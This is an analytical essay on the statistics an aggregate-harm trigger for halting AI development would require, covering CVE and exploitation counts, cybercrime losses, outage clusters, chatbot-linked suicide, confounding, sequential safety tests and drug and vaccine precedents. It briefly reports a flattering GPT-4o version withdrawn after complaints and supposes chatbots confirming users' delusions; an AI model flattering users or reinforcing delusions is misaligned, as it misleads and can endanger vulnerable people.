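A reported software flaw usually receives a public identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

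The number of published software flaws has also risen for reasons other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that the organisations which assign identifiers have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention. More organisations can now issue identifiers, too. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but does not calculate the ratio between them.

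VulnCheck estimates that about 1.4% of published flaws are exploited. If that share held steady, the number of exploited flaws would rise from about 670 when 48,150 are published to about 1,400 when 100,222 are. The share has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, mainly because the number of published flaws grew so much. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives VulnCheck figures showing that newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%.

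Attackers may be slow to catch up. Garrity notes that they often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so it is too early to know whether exploitation will follow the same curve. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

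Google's researchers found a sharper rise, of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the flaw was, and attack firms that haven't installed the patch yet. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, more than three times as many as Google found in eight, so a trigger based on exploited flaws would depend heavily on whose list it used.

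### Why a flaw is not a loss

A security flaw causes a financial loss only when an attacker uses it against a firm that hasn't fixed it and steals or disrupts something of value. If a defender finds it first, the discovery may prevent a loss. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for flaws in general.

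An attack may cause no financial loss. VulnCheck runs decoy servers to see what attackers do, and *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days on decoys running a medical records program. The attacks started within a day of the program's flaws receiving identifiers. The attackers stole database credentials and installed software that would let them return, but the decoys held no patient records. All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a few people may have carried them out.

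None of the eight flaws in that campaign appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use the program. If some of them suffered the same attacks, an official who relied on the catalogue would have had no warning from it.

### What the reported losses leave out

The FBI's figures for losses from hacking are very low. In 2025 it received about 3,600 complaints of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Reported losses came to $32 million, about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI says this total normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of hiring outside specialists to repair the damage. Some victims report no loss. A hospital that refused to pay a ransom and spent a month working on paper could add nothing to the total.

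Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they reported no losses. This count is very weak evidence of how often attackers use AI, because a victim who finds a locked computer can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Many fraud losses also go unreported. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, thinks the FBI's totals are probably only a fraction of actual losses. Some victims don't report fraud because they haven't yet discovered it. According to SecureWorld, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded.

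Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the FBI's total as a lower bound. For the worldwide cost of cybercrime, they use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers who produced it scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and used cybersecurity spending as a third guide. The estimate includes defence and response costs but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Anterola and colleagues consider it accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

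On that estimate, AI would reach $1 billion a year in damage by causing only 0.2% of the total, or between 0.1% and 1% across the whole interval. A worldwide trigger of $1 billion would very likely have been met already. A $25 billion trigger, 5% of the central estimate, would avoid this, but the uncertainty about the total would be many times larger than the trigger.

### When one event dominates the total

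In February 2025 the FBI announced that North Korea had stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. This theft exceeded the combined losses in all 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. Each of the FBI's hacking categories totals less than $1.5 billion, so the $20.9 billion figure probably excludes the theft. Had the FBI counted it and labelled it as AI-related, the AI-related total would have been $2.4 billion, with 63% coming from this one event.

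Losses like these have a heavy tail: enormous events are rare but still make up a large part of the long-run total. For example, one hypothetical kind of crime consists of 10,000 frauds a year at $90,000 each, for a steady $900 million. Another consists of 1,000 small break-ins a year at $100,000 each, plus an $8 billion cyberattack about once a decade, which also averages $900 million a year. The frauds would never meet a trigger set at $1 billion in total annual losses, while the cybercrimes would meet it about once a decade, each time because of a single attack.

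For independent losses with a heavy tail and a high threshold T, there is a useful approximation:

P(total loss in a year > T) ≈ n × P(a single loss > T)

Here n is the number of losses in the year. If the total exceeds T, the most likely explanation is that a single loss exceeded T by itself. A trigger meant for cumulative harm would then be set off by a discrete catastrophe, which a single-incident test might have caught anyway.

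Quiet years are misleading for the same reason. In the invented example, cyberattack losses usually total $100 million a year, a ninth of their long-run average. There is a 59% chance that five years of records would not include the large attack.

AI could also increase the share of successful attacks that cause extreme losses, for instance by helping one group exploit the same flaw at thousands of firms before they can repair it. Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main calculations, which assume that AI increases the number of attacks and their chance of success but not the damage from each success. This omitted effect may be the most important one for a government worried about catastrophe.

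### Seven outages in a week

Counting cases over a short period carries a different danger, which is that unrelated events can look like one event. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, seven large organisations had serious technical failures. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the explanations that had emerged by late November:

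| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, grounding flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures | An outage in its own system |
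| November 17 | Apple | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Maintenance, or security patching |

Many people suspected that the outages had a common cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic buying. But the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

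A week like this can happen by chance. If such outages occur independently at an average of two a week, the probability that at least one week in a year has seven or more is about 21%. If the average is one a week, it is only about 0.4%. Without a record of how often these failures normally happen, we can infer very little from the cluster. News coverage can also make a cluster look larger, since trouble signing in to a hotel website might have attracted little attention in a calmer month.

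One of the seven outages had an indirect connection with AI. The NSA said that its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find those flaws. An official who read only the NSA's statement would have missed this connection, but it would still have been wrong to blame AI for most of the seven outages.

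Gomez and colleagues require a shared cause, which would guard against the second mistake. Their rules might correctly group the NSA's failure with other outages that followed the PHP repairs. It is less clear that those outages should count as harm from AI. The repairs disrupted some systems, but leaving the flaws open might have caused far greater losses, and the losses that patching prevented don't appear in any figures.

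## The statistical evidence an aggregate trigger would need

An official who wanted to halt AI development because of a total number of deaths would have four statistical tasks. The first is to set a baseline, the number of deaths to expect without AI. The second is to measure what epidemiologists call exposure, which here means who used which AI model, how much and when. The third is to work out how many of the deaths AI caused. The fourth is to set a rule that keeps repeated checks from producing false alarms, because the official would check the figures every month.

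Suicide among chatbot users is a good worked example because deaths are easy to count and the baseline is large. The same methods would work for fraud if officials counted financially ruined victims. They work poorly for dollar losses, because one enormous theft can exceed all other losses that year combined.

### How many deaths it takes to see an effect

This example uses a round figure of 80,000 ChatGPT users who would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the deaths are independent, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 283 here. Fifty extra deaths, roughly the number in SB 53, would be less than a fifth of one standard deviation. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect them about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would raise an alarm without them.

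To work out how many deaths would be enough, let E be the expected number of deaths and r the relative risk, which is the death rate among users divided by the rate among comparable people who don't use the chatbot.

1. If the chatbot has no effect, the count exceeds E + 1.645√E about 5% of the time. Officials raise the alarm above that line.
2. If the chatbot does have an effect, the count averages rE. Its standard deviation is still close to √E, as long as r is close to 1.
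3. To raise the alarm 80% of the time, officials need rE to lie 0.842 standard deviations above the line, so rE ≥ E + 1.645√E + 0.842√E.
4. Rearranging gives (r − 1)√E ≥ 2.487, or E ≥ 6.2/(r − 1)².

Detecting a relative risk of 1.05 therefore requires about 2,500 expected deaths, and detecting one of 1.01 requires about 62,000. Expected deaths among ChatGPT's users would reach 2,500 in eleven days and 62,000 in a little over nine months. Fifty extra deaths a year is a relative risk of 1.0006, which would require nearly 16 million expected deaths, or about 200 years of data. Chance variation therefore rules out a threshold of fifty, but it would not hide an effect of several hundred deaths a year from officials who knew the baseline exactly.

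### Baselines and exposure

Researchers wouldn't know the expected number of suicides exactly. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), a study of the 988 suicide hotline used trends since 1999 to forecast 39,901 deaths over two and a half years, with a 95% confidence interval of 38,924 to 40,878. That is a margin of about 980 deaths either way, compared with about 390 from Poisson variation alone. An effect of 2%, or about 800 deaths, would fall within the interval.

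A baseline also goes out of date. One from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gets less reliable every year, while a recent one already includes whatever harm chatbots do. Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger that responds to an abnormal change in the rate of harm rather than to the presence of harm. That would help with harms that never stop, but if monitoring starts in 2027, the harm already occurring in 2026 would count as normal.

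Exposure matters because recorded cases can rise when AI becomes more dangerous, when more people use it, or when more cases get into the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the total miles driven. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from the press. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The results agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

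Incidents in the press-based record stayed roughly level between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.274). They conclude that expert panels should decide what phase a type of harm has reached, because automatic rules based on counts performed poorly. This is a problem for a halt trigger, since much of its appeal is that nobody has to make the judgement afterwards.

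Outsiders have no measure of exposure to chatbots equivalent to miles driven for cars, though the chatbot companies could produce one from their logs. For this reason, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating harm and exposure separately. It adds that nobody has validated a method for monitoring AI after release.

Medical records are a poor substitute for logs. The Danish search of psychiatric records found only 181 notes about chatbots, according to PsyPost. They covered about one patient in 430, and far more must have used a chatbot. If a researcher counted everyone else as a non-user, the comparison group would include many users. If a third of that group used chatbots, a true relative risk of 1.05 would look like 1.033, and a study would need more than twice as many deaths to detect it.

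### Why more data doesn't cure confounding

Confounding, where a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, is a harder problem than sample size. The obvious candidate here is distress, since distressed people may seek out a chatbot and are also more likely to kill themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, and a wish for company or escape explained part of the link.

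A small difference in who uses chatbots can make chatbots appear to cause suicides even if they don't. Suppose that 5% of people are severely distressed and ten times as likely as others to die by suicide, that 60% of them use chatbots compared with 50% of everyone else, and that chatbots have no effect on suicide risk. Users will still die by suicide at a rate 12.5% higher than non-users. Someone who compared these rates without accounting for distress would wrongly attribute almost 9,000 out of 80,000 suicides among users to chatbots.

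Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, simulated a weak confounder and an exposure that had no effect. As they enlarged the sample, the confidence interval narrowed around a relative risk above 1, which works out at about 1.17 for their settings, even though the true value was 1.

Their remedy is to measure the bias with negative controls, outcomes that the exposure almost certainly didn't cause. For vaccines against the 2009 swine flu, they picked 93 of these, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. If vaccinated people seem to bruise their toes more often, something is wrong with the comparison. Let b be the logarithm of the estimated relative risk for the outcome of interest and s its standard error. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the bias across the negative controls. The corrected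 test statistic is:

z = (b − m) / √(σ² + s²)

A bigger sample shrinks s toward zero but does not change σ. If σ were 0.05, meaning that the bias typically varied by about 5% from one outcome to the next, no amount of data could make a relative risk below about 1.09 statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level. A 1% effect, or 800 deaths a year among ChatGPT's users, could therefore never reach significance.

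The method assumes that the bias in the outcome of interest resembles the bias in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues admit that this is a leap of faith, though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. The assumption is harder to defend for chatbots than for vaccines, because distress may be closely related to suicide but barely related to a control such as hepatitis C. Officials would therefore need negative controls that distress also affects.

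### What different studies could settle

An interrupted time series compares the trend before a sudden change with what happens afterwards. In its simplest form, the expected outcome on day t is:

a + b·t + D·(c + d·t)

D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and t is 0 on the day of the change. c measures an immediate jump, and d measures a change in the trend. The method is convincing when the change is abrupt and nothing else happens at the same time, but ChatGPT spread gradually, and its spread overlapped with the hotline's launch, the end of the pandemic and many other changes.

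Changes to individual chatbots are more abrupt. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which companies altered, restricted or shut down chatbots that people used as companions, and analyses 19 of them using Reddit posts. Language expressing anxiety, stress, suicidal feelings and grief increased as soon as the changes took effect. To allow for wider trends, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

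The rise is probably real, but its estimated size is hard to trust. Events were listed only if users had reacted badly or had lost their companion altogether, which biases the results toward finding bad reactions. Upset users may also post more than contented ones, and posts about suicidal feelings are weak evidence of actual suicides.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

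*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 3,451 users of the companion app Replika on Reddit for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It matched them with similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the matched users'. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but people may download Replika just after a divorce or a death in the family, when they would have written more about grief and loneliness anyway.

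A staggered roll-out would help if a product reached different places at different times for reasons unrelated to mental health. The hotline research shows how hard that condition is to meet. Suicides among young people fell 18% below the forecast where calls rose most, but they were also 10.6% below it in the ten states where calls rose least, so either something besides the hotline was reducing suicides or the forecast was too high. Suicides among people over 65, who seldom call, were 4.5% below forecast. In favor of a hotline effect, AJMC reports that England had no similar fall and that American cancer deaths, which the researchers used as a negative control, didn't change significantly. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, points out that states with heavy use may also be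 investing more in suicide prevention generally. States where people use chatbots heavily probably differ in other ways too.

Age limits offer another natural comparison. Character.AI, a companion app, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, so researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change. But some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or moved to another app, and there are few suicides among 17- and 18-year-olds to compare.

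If chat logs were linked to health records, a researcher could check whether each person has more emergencies in weeks of heavy chatbot use than in their other weeks. In the vaccine data, comparing people with themselves had very little bias, while comparing rates with the previous year's had a lot. The method could be more biased for chatbots, because people may well use them most in their worst weeks, whereas they don't choose the date of a flu jab because they feel suicidal. The timing of messages would help a little, since a crisis that began before the heavy use is hard to blame on it.

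The cleanest evidence would come from randomized product changes. OpenAI could, for example, give a new model to a random half of its users and to the other half three months later. Randomization deals with confounding, including by unknown factors. The trial would have to be very large, however, because the number of suicides in each group varies by chance. Detecting a relative risk of 1.05 would take about 5,000 suicides in each group, or about 50 million users in each group for a year. An outcome ten times as common, perhaps hospital treatment for self-harm, would need a tenth as many users.

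Only a few companies have that many users, and they would have to link user accounts to death or hospital records, which raises privacy problems. A company also couldn't ethically assign people to a model it believed was more dangerous, although it could randomize the order in which users receive a safety improvement. Such an experiment would compare one model with another, so it wouldn't measure the overall effect of having chatbots. This limitation matters less for a decision to halt, because officials mainly need to know how much harm the next model would add.

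### From a higher rate to a cause

Suppose that officials have somehow established r. The share of deaths among users that exceeds the baseline, called the excess fraction, is:

(rE − E) / rE = (r − 1) / r

If the relative risk r is 2, half of the deaths are excess deaths. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not to have caused a harm, and some American courts have treated a relative risk above 2 as the statistical equivalent of that standard.

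| Relative risk | Excess fraction | Extra deaths a year on a baseline of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 800 |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 40,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 80,000 |

At a relative risk of 1.05, there would be 84,000 deaths a year, 4,000 of them extra. Based on the statistics alone, the chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one death would be less than one in twenty, so every lawsuit in which a family relied on those statistics would fail. An aggregate trigger could count harm that no individual claimant can prove, which is perhaps the best statistical argument for having one.

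The excess fraction can understate the probability that a chatbot caused a given death because, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the 1980s, it can miss deaths that an exposure brings forward. If a chatbot caused a hundred people to die in March instead of the following December, the total for the year wouldn't change, and the excess fraction would be zero.

Prevented deaths create a similar gap. Suppose a chatbot causes 40 deaths and prevents 30 in a group where 100 people would otherwise have died. The total is 110 deaths, so r is 1.1 and the excess fraction is 9%. But the chatbot caused 40 of the 110, or 36%. For a harmful exposure, the excess fraction is therefore better read as the minimum share of deaths the exposure caused, provided confounding hasn't inflated r.

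An average can also hide a small group at high risk. If chatbots multiplied the risk by six for people who account for 1% of baseline deaths, perhaps by confirming their delusions, and had no effect on anyone else, the overall relative risk would be only 1.05. Within that group, however, the excess fraction would be 83%, and a family with a disturbing transcript might have a strong case. The distinction also matters for policy, because protecting a small, identifiable group may not require a halt.

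### Checking the figures every month

If officials repeat a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%. If they test each month's deaths separately for a year, it reaches 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If they test the running total instead, the chance grows more slowly because successive totals overlap, but with enough checks a false alarm becomes practically certain.

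Vaccine safety researchers have a standard solution. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain and extend, compares two probabilities. One is the probability of the observed count at whatever relative risk above 1 fits it best, and the other is its probability at a relative risk of 1. If μ is the total number of cases expected so far and c is the larger number observed, the best-fitting relative risk is c/μ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is then:

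LLR = μ − c + c·ln(c/μ)

Officials raise the alarm when the LLR passes a critical value, which they look up in advance based on how long they plan to watch. If they plan to stop after 20 expected cases, the critical value is 3.63, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an older tool from factory quality control. It requires the user to choose a relative risk r worth detecting, and it updates a score S each month from that month's cases cₜ and expected cases μₜ:

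Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + cₜ·ln r − (r − 1)·μₜ)

Cases above expectation raise the score, and months with few cases lower it, but never below zero. Here is an invented example for a clinic that expects two cases a month, with r set at 2 for the CUSUM.

| Month | New cases | Total observed / expected | MaxSPRT | CUSUM | MaxSPRT after a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 / 2 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
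| 2 | 4 | 7 / 4 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 / 6 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 / 8 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 / 10 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 5 | 23 / 12 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 1.53 |

MaxSPRT raises the alarm in month 6. In the last column, the same six months follow a year with exactly two cases a month, and the test stays far below its alarm threshold because the normal year dilutes the increase. The CUSUM isn't affected, since it would have stayed at zero all year. This makes it a better fit for a chatbot that a company updates every few weeks. However, it has no overall error rate. Officials choose its threshold according to how often they can tolerate a false alarm, and if they run it long enough they will get one.

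These methods work well for large effects. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that, with a true relative risk of 2 and a limit of 20 expected cases, MaxSPRT raises the alarm 92% of the time, after about seven expected cases on average. If officials also wait for at least six actual cases, the detection rate rises to 95% and the alarm comes slightly sooner. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on the records of about eight million insured Americans. The trial detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two harmless ones.

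But the smallest relative risk in Kulldorff and Silva's power calculations is 1.5, and chatbots' effect on suicide is probably much smaller. At the scale of chatbot use, a small error in the forecast of expected deaths could cause a false alarm, because MaxSPRT treats that forecast as exact. With 80,000 expected deaths a year and a critical value of 5, if officials' forecast was too low and deaths ran 10% above it, the test would raise an alarm in less than a week, even if chatbots had no effect. If deaths ran only 1% above the forecast, the false alarm would come after about fifteen months.

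The American researchers who pioneered this kind of monitoring had a similar problem when they tested their system by comparing two whooping cough vaccines, an older one known to cause more seizures and a newer one. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizures had risen over time, probably because data collection had improved, and this counted against the newer vaccine. Recorded cases of chatbot-linked self-harm are also rising while clinicians are learning to ask about chatbots, so some of the increase may reflect better detection.

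Some recorded cases will also turn out to be mistakes, for instance when a coroner decides that an apparent suicide was an accident. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* works out how to adjust the test. Officials can add cases they missed at the next check without raising the false-alarm rate, but cases they counted wrongly are a problem because the alarm may already have gone off.

### What voluntary reports can add

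If companies won't release their logs, officials could ask the public for reports, as medicines regulators do. Nobody knows how many people stay silent, so analysts often compare proportions within the reports:

reporting ratio = (share of reports about product A that mention the harm) / (the same share for other products)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention self-harm, compared with 100 of 10,000 about its rivals. The ratio of the two shares is 2. Then a newspaper publishes a story about the chatbot, and 30 families report cases from previous years. The ratio rises to 4.9 without any new harm. If the company had instead raised its prices and drawn 4,000 reports about billing, the ratio would have fallen to 0.4, also with no change in harm.

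Publicity also affects which problems people notice. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew about a week after complaints began to spread online. The behaviour affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Complaints about a fault that harmed a few isolated people in private might never have spread. The researchers propose permanent systems for collecting and adding up individual reports, and say they know of no public one in mainstream use for AI.

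*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed statistical method for such a system. The method is designed to find groups that suffer more than their share of harm. For each group G, the analyst must know p, the group's share of the product's users. The analyst then tests whether q, the group's share of the reports, is more than β times p, where the analyst chooses β.

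Over-representation among reports could simply mean that a group complains more. To deal with this, Dai and colleagues define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its rate of reporting divided by its rate of actual harm. If that ratio is at most b times the average for the population, then:

relative risk of the group ≥ β / b

For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% and some group files 1.75 times its proportionate share of reports, its members suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. Analysts can't determine the limit on over-reporting from the reports themselves, so they have to assume it or estimate it from another source.

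An alternative version estimates the actual rate of harm in the group. It requires assumptions about how often people report real harm (t) and how often they report harm that didn't happen (f), both relative to the average reporting rate. If t is greater than f, the rate of harm is at least (β − f)/(t − f). With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm, but this result depends heavily on the assumed values of t and f.

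Reports arrive one at a time, so the test has to allow for repeated looks. Two of the paper's three procedures count the reports from each group and raise the bar to allow for continual checking. One of these has an exact guarantee against false alarms, while the other is faster but has a guarantee only for large samples. The third works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each report coming from the group. After each report, the stake is multiplied by:

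1 + λ·(x − βp)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the procedure adjusts as it goes. With λ = 1 and βp = 0.2, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group isn't over-represented, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%. Testing many groups requires a higher target, which is $290 for 29 groups and a 10% overall chance of a false alarm.

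Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With β = 3, it flagged them after 80 and 302 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk, so the method found the right people from little data. The researchers already knew to search for myocarditis, but they suggest that early case studies could have led an official to search for it too.

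Their other test used American mortgage applications from 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and looked for this harm in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one under three assumptions about who would complain. In the first row of the table, people with a good reason to complain are the most likely to do so, and in the last row they are the least likely. The figures are averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

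| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (one ordering never finished) | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Bad reporting made the alarm come sooner, but the flagged groups had suffered less. The betting test was reasonably robust to bad reporting, but the faster counting procedure was not. In one setting (β = 1.6, with mostly unjustified complaints), it flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. The exact counting procedure erred toward flagging too little, and for β = 1.8 with mostly justified complaints, it never finished within 40,000 reports.

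The method's main limitation as a halt trigger is that it detects unequal harm, not total harm. If a chatbot harmed all kinds of users equally, no group would be over-represented and the test would never raise an alarm, however many people died. An official could instead treat the users of one chatbot as a group among all chatbot users. But after a well-publicised death, that chatbot's users might report at five times the usual rate. With b = 5, a chatbot with four times its proportional share of reports would have a guaranteed relative risk of only 0.8, which is no evidence of extra harm. The method would be more useful for discovering that a chatbot is especially dangerous to a group such as teenagers, which would point toward restricting the product.

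### False halts and late ones

Officials can make false alarms rarer only by missing more real harm or by waiting longer. Suppose they test 100 new models, ten of which raise users' suicide rate by 5%, and judge each one after a period in which 2,500 suicides would be expected at the usual rate. Even with a perfect baseline and no confounding, if they accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they catch eight of the ten harmful models and halt development by mistake four or five times. If they cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, they almost never halt by mistake but catch only about three of the ten. To catch eight again, they would have to wait until about 6,200 suicides would be expected.

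For ChatGPT's users as a whole, that would take four weeks instead of eleven days, a small difference compared with the time it takes to compile death records. For a smaller group with 500 expected suicides a year, it would take twelve years instead of five, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

A late halt allows new models to do extra harm in the meantime, while a false halt delays the benefits of better models and might make people ignore the next alarm. If officials also withdrew a chatbot, they could directly hurt some of its users. Do and colleagues found that people reacted worse when a change cut them off from a companion. Reactions were also worse on several measures when the company gave them no practical help with the transition.

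Let F be the loss from a false halt, L the loss from failing to halt when the harm is real, and p the probability that it is real. Halting is the better choice when p·L > (1 − p)·F, or p > F/(F + L). If L is ten times F, officials should halt once p passes 1 in 11. Someone who sees small harms as a warning of catastrophe would set L much higher and halt on weaker evidence. But ten in eleven of the halts that officials ordered at the 1-in-11 threshold would turn out to be false halts, and a government might struggle to keep to the rule after the first two or three.

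## How an aggregate trigger could be built

Regulators of medicines and vehicles already decide when a growing number of cases is enough to act on. They have sometimes acted within months on very weak evidence, but dangerous products have also stayed on sale for years.

### A vaccine and a painkiller

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report from the American public health agency CDC, compared these cases with the number expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June 1, so 14 to 16 of them should have developed the condition within a week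 of a dose even if the vaccine was harmless. The reports included only 11 cases that developed within a week.

A simple count showed no excess. But the CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so it checked two other sources. At a California health care provider, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants. That figure came from a single sick infant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, three infants fell ill within a week of a dose, a rate also nearly six times the usual rate in New York.

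CDC considered none of this conclusive but recommended postponing vaccination. It expected better data within months, and the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a delay would do little harm. The manufacturer stopped distribution at about the same time. In October, when the vaccine had been in use for less than fourteen months, an expert committee found a significant increase in the condition and withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. CDC later estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

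The committee warned that its decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide, or roughly one in every 200 born, so many countries would have gained from a vaccine even with this side effect. The manufacturer still withdrew it, and Americans had no replacement until 2006. A country that halted AI development because of harms to its own citizens could similarly deprive other countries of new models that would have benefited them more.

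Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, stayed on sale for more than five years after its approval in 1999. In 2000, a trial found about five times as many heart attacks among patients on a high dose as among patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. A warning about heart attacks and strokes went onto the label in April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

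Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004 because of a second randomized trial. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports that people taking the drug had 1.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for people taking a placebo. The FDA, the American drug regulator, had not required the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). Merck's chief executive thought the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but said that patients had alternatives, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

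In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004), an FDA drug safety official, told the US Senate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He compared this to two to four airliners falling from the sky every week for five years. The estimate came from applying the risks in Merck's trials to American patients. His own study of patient records gave nearly 28,000, so even after Vioxx was withdrawn, the best estimates differed by as much as a factor of five.

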